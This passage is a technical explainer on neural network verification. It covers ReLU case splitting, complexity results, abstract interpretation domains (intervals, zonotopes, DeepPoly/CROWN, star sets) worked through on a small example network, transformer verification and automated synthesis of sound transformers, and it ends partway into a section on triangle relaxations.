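# Neural network verification by abstraction and refinement

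## The question a verifier answers and why exact answers are expensive

Neural network verification applies formal methods (the mathematical proof of facts about computer programs) to neural networks. A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers whose internal constants a training algorithm has tuned on example data. An engineer can learn almost nothing about how the function behaves by reading those constants. Testing is also limited, because the inputs usually form a continuum and tests check only finitely many points. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a rule, and looks for either a proof that the rule holds everywhere in the region or an input in the region that breaks it.

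### Networks and ReLU

In a feed-forward network, the computing units, or neurons, sit in layers, and values pass from the input layer through one or more hidden layers to the output layer. A hidden neuron multiplies each value from the preceding layer by a fixed number (a weight), adds the products and another fixed number (a bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The activation function that matters most for verification is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

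All the difficulty of exact verification comes from ReLU. Without activation functions, a network of any depth would be a single linear function, and finding its largest output would be a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Computers solve linear programs efficiently even at large sizes.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show most of what follows:

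- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- a1 = ReLU(z1) and a2 = ReLU(z2)
- y = a1 + a2

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and all biases are zero. For example, if x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 1, then z1 = 0.5 and z2 = −1.5, so a1 = 0.5, a2 = 0 and y = 0.5.

### Verification queries

A verification query consists of a network, an input region and a forbidden output condition. The verifier must determine whether any input in the region produces an output that meets that condition. In the standard form, which *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) adopts without loss of generality, every input has a lower and an upper limit, so the region is a box, and the forbidden condition is that a single output y exceeds a constant c. For the two-neuron network, one such query is whether y can exceed 2.5.

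The two possible answers take their names from logic. SAT, for "satisfiable", means that some input in the region, called a counterexample, meets the forbidden condition. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the network is safe for this query. Newcomers often find these names confusing because SAT is the unfavorable result.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a query UNSAT when a counterexample exists, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides the query. Neither property implies the other. A program that returns "unknown" for every query is sound but useless. A program that tries a million random inputs and declares UNSAT if it finds no counterexample always gives an answer, but the answer is sometimes wrong. Useful incomplete verifiers prove some queries UNSAT and return "unknown" for others.

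### Image classifiers and aircraft

Researchers most often check image classifiers for local robustness. A classifier takes pixel values as input and outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can change the label. A network is δ-locally-robust at an image x if every image that differs from x by at most δ in each pixel value gets the same label as x. The input region is therefore a box of half-width δ around x. To put this query in the form "y exceeds c", one adds an output neuron that computes a rival class's score minus the original label's score, and asks whether it can exceed 0. With ten classes, this takes nine queries, one for each rival.

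The boxes are tiny but have many dimensions. In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, one set of queries lets each pixel value move by 1/255 of its range. Another concerns VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that its perturbations range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one image, and it does not establish that the image's original label was right.

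Safety rules for a controller look quite different, and the best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost determine which network to use. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and five outputs, which score "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

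Earlier certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten rules for the networks and tried to prove that the networks followed them. Rule 1 covers an intruder that is distant and much slower than the system's own aircraft, and requires the clear-of-conflict score to stay at or below 1500. This is the standard form with c = 1500. Rule 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and closing, and requires that clear-of-conflict not have the lowest score.

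Their verifier proved rule 3 for all 42 networks it applied to. For rule 1 it returned UNSAT on 41 networks, which took about 394,500 seconds (roughly four and a half days), and timed out on the other four. Rule 2, which requires that clear-of-conflict never be the worst-scored option when the intruder is far away, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A SAT answer can therefore mean that the rule was badly chosen rather than that the network is bad. For rule 8 the verifier found a real defect, an input on which the network's output differed from the original lookup table.

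Katz and colleagues prove in the same paper that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete. However, the program they ran for these experiments used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledge that rounding errors mean the program is not guaranteed to be sound.

### Phases, and the count of cases

A ReLU neuron is in its active phase when its input z is positive, where it outputs z, and in its inactive phase when z is negative, where it outputs 0. (At z = 0 both phases give the same output.) Once the phase is known, the neuron is linear. Sometimes a rough calculation of the range of z over the input box is enough to determine the phase. If the known bounds don't determine it, the neuron is called unstable.

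In the two-neuron network, z1 and z2 can each take any value from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable and there are four combinations of phases. Each combination holds on its own part of the input square, where y is a linear function.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Where it holds | y there | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 2·x1 | 2, wherever x1 = 1 |
| active | inactive | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
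| inactive | active | −x2 ≥ \|x1\| | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | −x1 ≥ \|x2\| | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum of y is therefore 2, so the query "can y exceed 2.5?" is UNSAT. If the threshold were 1.5, the answer would be SAT, with (1, 0) as one counterexample.

In this example, it is quicker to check only the corners of the square. Both hidden neurons feed into y with positive weights, so y is convex (it bends only upwards) and must reach its maximum at a corner. But a negative weight into the output can destroy convexity, and even when the function is convex, a box with d inputs has 2^d corners. Soltanalian (2026) gives an example of a convex network that is hard to maximize in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. Each vertex of a graph gets one input between 0 and 1, and the network adds up |xi − xj| over all edges, using two ReLUs per edge.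 The maximum equals the size of the graph's largest cut, which is the greatest number of edges that can run between two groups when the vertices are split in two. Finding that number is a classic hard problem.

A network with n unstable neurons has up to 2^n combinations of phases, each with its own linear program. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network are unstable, that is about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Many of them cannot occur for any input, and the number that can depends on how many inputs the network has. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound on the order of w^(h·d) linear pieces for a network with d inputs, h hidden layers and at most w neurons in each. For five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, this is roughly 10^51, ignoring constant factors, which is far below 2^300 but still too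 many to enumerate.

### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Katz and colleagues gave the standard reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the enumeration. They showed that deciding a verification query for a ReLU network is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (P ≠ NP).

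The proof turns 3-SAT problems into networks. In 3-SAT, the task is to find values that make every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to compute a clause with terms q1, q2 and q3, because 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all are 0. Adding up the results gives the number of true clauses, so the problem has a solution exactly when the sum can reach the total number of clauses.

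Network inputs are continuous, though, so the construction has to restrict them to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added a few neurons to force each input close to one of the two values. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that those neurons also accept some intermediate values. They fixed this by using ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also supplied a missing argument that a counterexample never needs an unmanageable number of digits. The theorem holds with both corrections. VNN-COMP now uses the construction in a benchmark of 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas, half of them solvable, so that the organisers know the right answers in advance.

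Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For the threshold form, *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether a single output stays at or below a given value is coNP-hard, again with one hidden layer. (coNP is NP with the roles of "yes" and "no" exchanged.) Froese and colleagues showed that listing the linear pieces one by one is essentially the best possible general method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP under which 3-SAT takes exponential time.

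These results all concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on every query, but they don't determine how long any particular network will take. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit. Since a stable neuron is a linear function, the number of unstable neurons matters much more than the total number of weights. A large network on a small box may therefore be easier to verify than a small network on a large box.

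The ACAS Xu experiments support this. The deepest chain of phase guesses averaged between 21 and 69 per rule, out of 300 neurons, and Katz and colleagues often saw that guessing about 10% of the phases produced bounds that fixed all the others. Reluplex solved all eight queries in a set of simple ones with a four-hour limit. Among general-purpose solvers, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and none of the four logic solvers solved more than two. In 2026 the competition organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, some of which had originally taken days.

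Other networks remain hard to verify, including some trained specifically to be provably robust. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries for such classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The timeout rate was 14.33% for the worst of the six networks.

Soltanalian examined whether hard networks depend on weights that line up exactly, by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. Unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy versions of every network, so a little random noise does not make all hard networks easy to verify. The argument still lets an adversary pick the starting network, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim that trained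 networks are usually hard.

### Over-approximation

If exact reasoning takes too much computation, a verifier can analyse an over-approximation of the network, a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more. If the over-approximation cannot produce a forbidden output, neither can the original, so an UNSAT result holds for both. If the over-approximation can produce one, that output may come from a behaviour the original does not have.

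In an example from Elboher and colleagues, the forbidden condition is an output above 14. At the input (0, 1), the stand-in outputs 16 but the original network outputs only 9. Such an input is called a spurious counterexample. It shows only that this stand-in was too coarse to decide the query. The usual response is refinement, which means making the stand-in more precise and trying again.

There are limits to how precise a fast approximation can be. Froese and colleagues proved that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves a related result about the smallest perturbation that changes a label, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate of its size within a factor of about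 ln n for a network with n neurons. So any method that is always fast and always sound must give very loose bounds on some networks, and only experiments can establish how loose the bounds are on the networks people care about.

One of the two main ways verifiers over-approximate is to keep the network as it is and bound the values inside it. For each neuron, the verifier computes a range, or a set of linear constraints, that is certain to contain every value the neuron can take. This loses information because the bounds do not fully track how neurons depend on each other. In the two-neuron network, a1 and a2 can each reach 2, but a1 does so only when x2 = 1 and a2 only when x2 = −1. Separate ranges for a1 and a2 would allow both to equal 2 at once. Such bounds can serve as an incomplete verifier on their own, and they also speed up exact search. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, recomputes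 them at every new state of the search (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). Each time the bounds settle a neuron's phase, they can halve the number of combinations left to examine.

The other way, network abstraction, replaces the network with a smaller one, usually by merging neurons. For a query of the form "can y exceed c?", the merging must ensure that the smaller network's output is at least as large as the original's on every input in the box. An ordinary verifier can then check the smaller network, which has fewer neurons and so fewer phases to guess. A verifier can also use both methods, bounding the values inside the smaller network while it searches.

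## Computing bounds layer by layer with abstract interpretation

Verifiers bound the values inside a network using abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977 for proving facts about ordinary programs. A program that accepts any integer has infinitely many possible runs, so they can't be checked one at a time. An abstract interpreter instead runs the program once, with each variable holding a set of possible values rather than a single value. *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters* (2025) explains the idea with a program that must never reach an error state. If the error is unreachable for the whole set, no input can trigger it.

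Gehr and colleagues applied the method to neural networks in 2018 with a system called AI2. According to *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026), AI2 represents fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers all as linear functions with conditions that determine which function applies. Feed-forward networks are in one respect easier to analyse than most programs, because they have no loops and a single pass from input to output is enough.

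### Abstract elements and abstract transformers

An abstract element is a finite description of a set of values. For example, the pair (−2, 2) can stand for all numbers from −2 to 2. An abstract domain is a family of such descriptions, and it determines which shapes of set the verifier can express. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) stress in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that the accuracy of the whole analysis depends on the choice of domain.

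For each type of layer, the domain needs an abstract transformer, a rule that takes an abstract element for the layer's inputs and returns one for its outputs. (These rules are unrelated to the transformer architecture of language models, which comes up later in this section.) If γ(s) is the set of points that an element s represents, then the rule f# for a layer f is sound when the output f(v) lies in γ(f#(s)) for every element s and every point v in γ(s). For a sound rule, γ(f#(s)) may also contain points that the layer cannot produce from γ(s).

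Sound rules can be chained. If the first layer's element contains every value that layer can output, and the second layer's rule is sound, then the second element contains every value the second layer can output, and so on through the network. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) divides the resulting proof into three tasks: representing the input region as an abstract element, pushing it through the network, and checking the output element against the property. Because the output element is an over-approximation, this check can prove a query UNSAT but cannot by itself establish SAT.

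A ReLU network needs only two rules, one for the affine step (weights and biases) and one for the ReLU. Stable neurons are linear and need no approximation, so the domains below differ in how they treat unstable neurons and how much they retain of the relations between neurons. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) note in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* that there is generally no single best sound transformer, because rules differ in how they trade precision against computation.

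### Intervals

The interval domain stores a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each neuron. The affine step, with weight matrix W and bias vector b, maps ranges with midpoint vector m and half-width vector r to ranges with midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], so an unstable neuron gets [0, u].

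In the two-neuron network, interval analysis gives z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 the range [−2, 2]. The computed range is then [0, 2] for each ReLU output and [0, 4] for y = a1 + a2, although the true maximum of y is 2. This is enough to prove that y never exceeds 4.5, but the query "can y exceed 2.5?" returns "unknown" because the computed upper bound of 4 is above 2.5.

Each step is exact for its own neuron. The error comes from storing the ranges of z1 and z2 separately. Since x1 = (z1 + z2)/2 and x2 = (z1 − z2)/2 must both lie between −1 and 1, the possible pairs (z1, z2) fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The separate ranges describe the square around that diamond, which has twice the diamond's area. The bound y ≤ 4 comes from the square's corner (2, 2), where x1 would have to be 2.

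This loss of precision has little to do with ReLU itself. The sum z1 + z2 equals 2·x1 and cannot exceed 2, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4. In a deep network, the loss recurs at every layer, and the ranges tend to widen until they are useless unless the network was trained to keep them narrow. One way to compensate is to split the input region into many small boxes. According to Ladner and colleagues, Agate, a new entrant in the 2026 competition, does this and uses plain intervals on every box.

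### Zonotopes

A zonotope tracks how neurons depend on each other by writing all of them in terms of the same unknowns, called noise terms. Each noise term ε1, ε2, … can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Every neuron has a centre c and one coefficient per noise term, so its value is c + g1·ε1 + g2·ε2 + … and its range is c ± (|g1| + |g2| + …). If two neurons share ε1, they move together when ε1 moves. The name refers to the shape of the set, a polytope that is symmetric about its centre.

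The affine step is exact. The verifier applies the weights to the centre and to each column of coefficients, and adds the bias to the centre. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* repeats an example from AI2 in which a single step gives tighter bounds than intervals do. The inputs are x1 = 1 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2 and x2 = 2 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε3, and the layer computes 2·x1 − x2. This equals 0.5ε1 + ε2 − 0.5ε3, which lies between −2 and 2. With intervals, x1 is in [0, 2] and x2 is in [1, 3], so the output bounds are [−3, 3]. The first bounds are tighter because x1 and x2 share ε1, which partly cancels.

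The ReLU step cannot be exact, because the output set has a bend in it and a zonotope does not. AI2 cut the set at z = 0, treated the two halves separately and then enclosed both results in one zonotope. DeepZ, which Singh and colleagues published later in 2018, replaced this with a direct formula. For an unstable neuron with range [l, u], the output is

a = λ·z + μ + μ·ε_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l / (2(u − l)).

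*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same form. The formula encloses the graph of ReLU in a slanted strip. The strip's upper edge joins the graph's endpoints, (l, 0) and (u, u), and its lower edge is parallel and passes through the bend at (0, 0). The new noise term stands for the unknown position within the strip. Each unstable neuron adds one such term, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) also describes.

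In the running example, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so z1 = ε1 + ε2 and z2 = ε1 − ε2. Both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, which gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. Then

- a1 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε3
- a2 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 − 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε4
- y = 1 + ε1 + 0.5ε3 + 0.5ε4

The two ε2 terms cancel in y, which captures a dependency that interval analysis loses. The range of y is [−1, 3]. Its upper bound is tighter than the interval bound of 4 but still above the threshold of 2.5. Its lower bound is looser than the interval bound of 0 because the strip includes negative values, which ReLU never outputs. Neither domain is always tighter, so a verifier can run both and keep the better bound at each end, here [0, 3].

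Any slope λ between 0 and 1 gives a sound strip if μ is set to half the largest gap between ReLU(z) and λz on the range. Choosing λ = u/(u − l) makes the strip as thin as possible.

Zonotopes are hard to use when the number of layers is not fixed in advance, as in models that apply one layer repeatedly until the result stops changing. The analysis then has to detect when the next set fits inside the current one, and checking whether one zonotope contains another takes a lot of computation. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the CH-Zonotope domain for this case, which adds a separate box-shaped error to each coordinate of an ordinary zonotope. The domain is designed to balance fast propagation, fast containment checks and precision, which none of the usual domains does, according to the paper.

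### Linear bounds on each neuron

The polyhedra domain, which Cousot and Halbwachs introduced in 1978, is more general than any of these. It includes every shape that linear inequalities can describe. Because the number of inequalities grows quickly, Singh and colleagues restricted the domain for networks in 2019 to a fixed number per neuron, and called the result DeepPoly. Zhang and colleagues derived nearly the same calculation, CROWN, in 2018 from optimisation rather than program analysis.

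In Gu and colleagues' description, a DeepPoly element gives each neuron four bounds: a number below, a number above, a linear function below and a linear function above. The linear functions take the neurons of earlier layers as arguments. An affine step needs no approximation, because the lower and upper functions are both equal to the step itself. For an unstable ReLU with range [l, u], the upper function is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and the lower function is any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

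α·z ≤ a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is the same as in DeepZ. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives an example in fractions. If x is between 0 and 1 and z = x − 3/4, then z lies in [−3/4, 1/4], and the upper line for a = ReLU(z) is z/4 + 3/16. Substituting z = x − 3/4 and x ≤ 1 gives a ≤ 1/4, the true maximum.

That substitution is how the method gets its bounds in general. Starting from the output, the verifier replaces each neuron by a linear function of the preceding layer, collects terms, and repeats until only the inputs are left. Only then does it insert the limits of the input box. This procedure, back-substitution, lets terms cancel before any range enters the calculation. In the running example the upper line is a ≤ 0.5z + 1 for both neurons, so

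y = a1 + a2 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1 + 0.5·z2 + 1 = 0.5·(2·x1) + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

If the verifier inserted the ranges one layer earlier, a1 ≤ 2 and a2 ≤ 2, it would be back at 4.

To get an upper bound on the output, the verifier substitutes the upper line where a neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. For a lower bound, it does the opposite. In a deeper network, the verifier needs l and u for each hidden neuron before it can draw that neuron's lines, so it runs a back-substitution for each hidden layer, from the first to the last.

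For each neuron, DeepPoly picks the slope α that minimizes the area between the two lines, which is α = 1 if u is larger than −l and α = 0 if it is smaller. This area is never larger than that of the DeepZ strip. For a neuron with range [−1, 3], for example, it is 2, while the strip's area is 3. For a symmetric range such as [−2, 2], both slopes give the same area and DeepPoly can pick either, but the lower bound on y is 0 with α = 0 and −2 with α = 1. Minimizing the area is only a rule of thumb, because the slope that gives the best bound depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron.

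### Choosing the lower slope by gradient steps

α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues published in 2021, uses the fact that every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line α·z for the ReLU. If z is positive, the output is z, and α·z is at most z. If z is negative, the output is 0, and α·z is at most 0. The final bound on the network's output is therefore correct for any slopes in this range, so the verifier can search for the slopes that make it tightest.

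The running query gives it nothing to adjust, because both output weights are positive and only the upper lines enter the bound on y. Change the output to w = a1 − a2 and the lower line of the second neuron comes in:

w ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1 − α·z2 = (0.5 − α)·x1 + (0.5 + α)·x2 + 1.

Over the input square this is at most |0.5 − α| + 0.5 + α + 1, which is 3 when α = 1. There the bound changes by 2 for each unit of α, so a gradient step with step size 0.1 lowers α to 0.8 and the bound to 2.6. The second step gives α = 0.6 and a bound of 2.2, and the third gives α = 0.4 and a bound of 2, which is the true maximum of w. If the verifier only had to prove that w cannot exceed 2.5, it could have stopped after two steps.

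After each gradient step, the verifier only has to clip each α back into the range from 0 to 1. Every intermediate bound is then proven correct, even if it is not the best one, so the search does not need to converge and a poor step size only wastes time.

Optimising the slopes helps more in deeper networks. The upper line of a neuron depends on its l and u, which depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so better slopes in early layers give tighter lines in later ones. α,β-CROWN optimises the bounds of hidden layers jointly with those of the output. (The β refers to the handling of splits in branch-and-bound search.) A neuron can also have a different slope for each later neuron being bounded, since each bound is a separate proof.

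Konstantin Kaulen's SuperSimple tests how far these bounds go without branch and bound. It first uses gradients to look for an input that is a counterexample, then runs CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if the bound is still too loose. Kaulen entered it in the 2026 competition as a baseline, partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to distinguish strong verifiers.

### Star sets

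Like a zonotope, a star set represents the neurons' values as a centre plus a weighted sum of vectors, but its weights must satisfy a list of linear inequalities, whereas a zonotope only limits each weight to [−1, 1]. As before, the affine step is exact because the layer transforms the centre and the vectors and leaves the inequalities unchanged. Tran and colleagues developed star sets for neural networks, along with ImageStars, a version for the image-shaped data in convolutional networks.

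The exact way to handle an unstable ReLU is to split the star at z = 0 into two, one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive. The approximate way is to keep a single star and add a variable a with the inequalities a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l). These inequalities enclose the ReLU graph in a triangle, the relaxation that the next section starts from.

Because the inequalities can be arbitrary, computing a neuron's range requires solving a linear program. For the approximate star in the running example, the program finds a maximum of 3 for y, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 with a1 = a2 = 1.5, although the true values of a1 and a2 at that input are both 1. The exact method ends with four stars, one for each combination of phases, whose maxima are 2, 2, 2 and 0. It therefore proves that y never exceeds 2.5, which every other method in this section fails to prove.

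Each exact star also records which inputs it came from, so when a query is SAT, the verifier can compute the complete set of counterexamples. With the threshold at 1.5, for example, the star in which both neurons are active yields all inputs with x1 > 0.75 and |x2| ≤ x1.

NNV, a Vanderbilt University tool built on star sets, tries these options in order of how much computation they need. It first samples inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a relaxed approximation, then a tighter one that uses zonotopes to filter out easy cases, and finally the exact method if the network is small enough. *NNV3* (2026) presents the latest version, which extends the tool beyond image classifiers to graph networks, video and uncertain weights.

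### What each domain costs

The table shows roughly how the amount of computation grows, ignoring constant factors, for a network with L layers of n neurons each and at most n inputs.

| Domain | Range of y in the example | Work to bound all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | L·n² |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | −1 to 3 | L²·n³ |
| Linear bounds (α = 0) | 0 to 3 | L²·n³ |
| Star sets, approximate | 0 to 3 | up to 2·L·n linear programs |
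| Star sets, exact | 0 to 2 | up to 2^(L·n) stars |

Computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice. With zonotopes, the affine step multiplies an n-by-n weight matrix by a table of coefficients that gains up to n columns at every layer. Albarghouthi notes that a verifier can save time by reducing the number of noise terms, but this loses precision. Linear bounds take more computation at deeper layers because back-substitution bounds the neurons of layer k by multiplying matrices back through all k − 1 earlier layers. α-CROWN repeats the back-substitution at each gradient step.

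For a network the size of ACAS Xu's, with six layers of 50 neurons, L·n² is 15,000 and L²·n³ is 4.5 million. A computer does either in a fraction of a second, so a search can recompute the bounds thousands of times. The difference becomes decisive for large image networks. The first two convolutional layers of VGG-16 have about 3.2 million neurons each, and a full table of coefficients from one of them to the 150,528 inputs would have about 4.8 × 10^11 entries, nearly two terabytes at four bytes each. Verifiers avoid the full table where they can, because each convolutional neuron depends on only a small patch of the image and stable neurons need no new bounds. Even so, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, identify memory as the practical limit, since the standard programs must fit all weights and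 relaxation coefficients on one graphics processor. They adapt two techniques from the training of large models to spread the data over several processors.

A hybrid method computes l and u for the hidden neurons with intervals, then does a single back-substitution from the output, which adds only L·n² operations for one output. Zhang and colleagues introduced this method, CROWN-IBP (IBP stands for interval bound propagation), in 2020 for training networks to be verifiably robust. However, the intervals give loose ranges for the hidden neurons, and a range that is too wide makes that neuron's upper line too high.

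### Zonotopes with constraints, and language models

PyRAT, the tool of Lemesle and colleagues at the French research institute CEA-List, came second in the 2024 competition and third in 2026. It switches between several zonotope domains, including the constrained zonotope, which adds linear conditions on the noise terms. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error* describes it, the analysis adds two constraints for each unstable neuron, which makes the result tighter but requires a linear-programming solver to compute the ranges. The constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z cut the DeepZ strip down to the triangle by removing exactly the parts that lie outside it. Plain zonotopes are fast because they need no solver, so the tighter analysis loses some of that advantage.

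For 2026, PyRAT's developers also added relational domains for queries that involve several inputs or networks at once. Shared noise terms suit these queries because two networks that receive the same input have the same ε terms in their outputs, so subtracting one output from the other cancels what they have in common.

Most of these methods assume layers that are linear or nearly linear. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, break this assumption because their attention mechanism multiplies two computed quantities together and then applies softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Smooth functions are usually approximated by a linear fit plus an interval that covers the fit's largest error. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes this approach when it applies the zonotopes of the verifier CORA to language models.

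The linear lower bound on a product can be chosen, much like the lower slope of a ReLU. If p and q both lie between −1 and 1, then p·q ≥ p + q − 1 and p·q ≥ −p − q − 1, and any weighted average of these two bounds is also valid. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, proposes two domains with adjustable parameters for these products, one of which takes weighted averages of linear bounds from earlier work. The paper reports verifying many robustness queries that existing methods could not, with an advantage that grows with the depth of the network. The earlier bounds already minimized the average gap to the true function, so these results further suggest that tightness measured at a single neuron is a poor guide to the bound at the output.

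Other researchers change the shape of the set. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses constrained polynomial zonotopes, in which noise terms can multiply one another and the constraints can be polynomials, so a product of two neurons needs no linear approximation. The experiments range from a synthetic transformer with 1,218 parameters to GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million. The perturbations change each coordinate of the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model, by up to a fixed amount.

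This kind of precision can require too much computation. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) starts from zonotopes with linear constraints and additional noise terms that can only be −1 or 1. These two-valued terms let a single element represent a set with a bend in it, which helps with softmax. But computing a range then means solving a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and this takes exponential time in the worst case. To make the domain usable on larger models, the paper uses Lagrangian duality, an optimisation technique that gives valid bounds without an exact solution.

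### Deriving the rules automatically

Each new activation function needs its own abstract transformer. Experts have mostly derived these by hand, and it is easy to make a mistake. For example, the bound a ≤ 0.5z + 1 is correct for ReLU when z lies in [−2, 2], but it fails when z can reach 6, where the bound gives 4 and ReLU gives 6. A transformer has to be correct for every possible range [l, u], and testing a few ranges does not prove that.

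In *ConstraintFlow*, Singh, Sarita and Mendis (2024) provide a small language in which a developer writes the rules of a domain as equations, and an automatic procedure that proves the rules sound for networks of any architecture up to a size limit. They report that the procedure handles the rules of leading verifiers within a few minutes.

Gu and colleagues use that checker to let a language model write the rules. The model gets a description of the function and the domain and proposes several candidates. A program checks each candidate for syntax errors, and a second language model tries to repair those that fail. A logic solver then either proves the candidate sound for all abstract elements or returns a counterexample. Because a failed proof alone gives the model little guidance, the system also computes how badly each candidate violates soundness, with 0 meaning sound. The next prompt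 includes the candidate with the smallest violation and its counterexample.

Gu and colleagues use HardSigmoid in the DeepPoly domain as their worked example. The function is 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and a straight line in between. They state that the literature contained no DeepPoly rule for it that is sound in all cases, and they chose it partly so that the model, the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick, could not reproduce a published answer. When the range of z includes both bends, the straight line between the two ends of the graph, which works as an upper bound for ReLU, lies above the function at −3 and below it at 3, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A line from (l, 0) through (3, 1) is a valid upper bound, and a line from (−3, 0) to (u, 1) is a valid lower one. Ranges that contain only one bend need different lines.

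They report that the rules found for common functions are about as precise as handwritten ones, and that the system also found sound rules for complicated functions that had none. They prove that, under some conditions, the loop finds a sound rule after finitely many rounds, but in practice they cap the number of attempts, so it can fail. The soundness of the rules does not depend on the language model, because the solver rejects any unsound rule the model proposes and the loop tries again.

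## Tighter relaxations: what they gain and what they cost

Linear bounds, zonotopes and approximate star sets all gave an upper bound of 3 on y, so none of them could rule out y exceeding 2.5, although the true maximum of y is 2. They gave the same bound because all three treat each ReLU separately. A tighter bound requires information about how neurons relate to each other or to their inputs, and using that information takes extra computation.

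### The triangle and its linear program

Approximate star sets use the triangle relaxation for each unstable ReLU: a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l). These inequalities describe the convex hull of the ReLU graph, which is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. Any set described by linear inequalities is convex, meaning that it contains every straight segment between two of its points, so no relaxation that uses only linear inequalities in z and a can be tighter.

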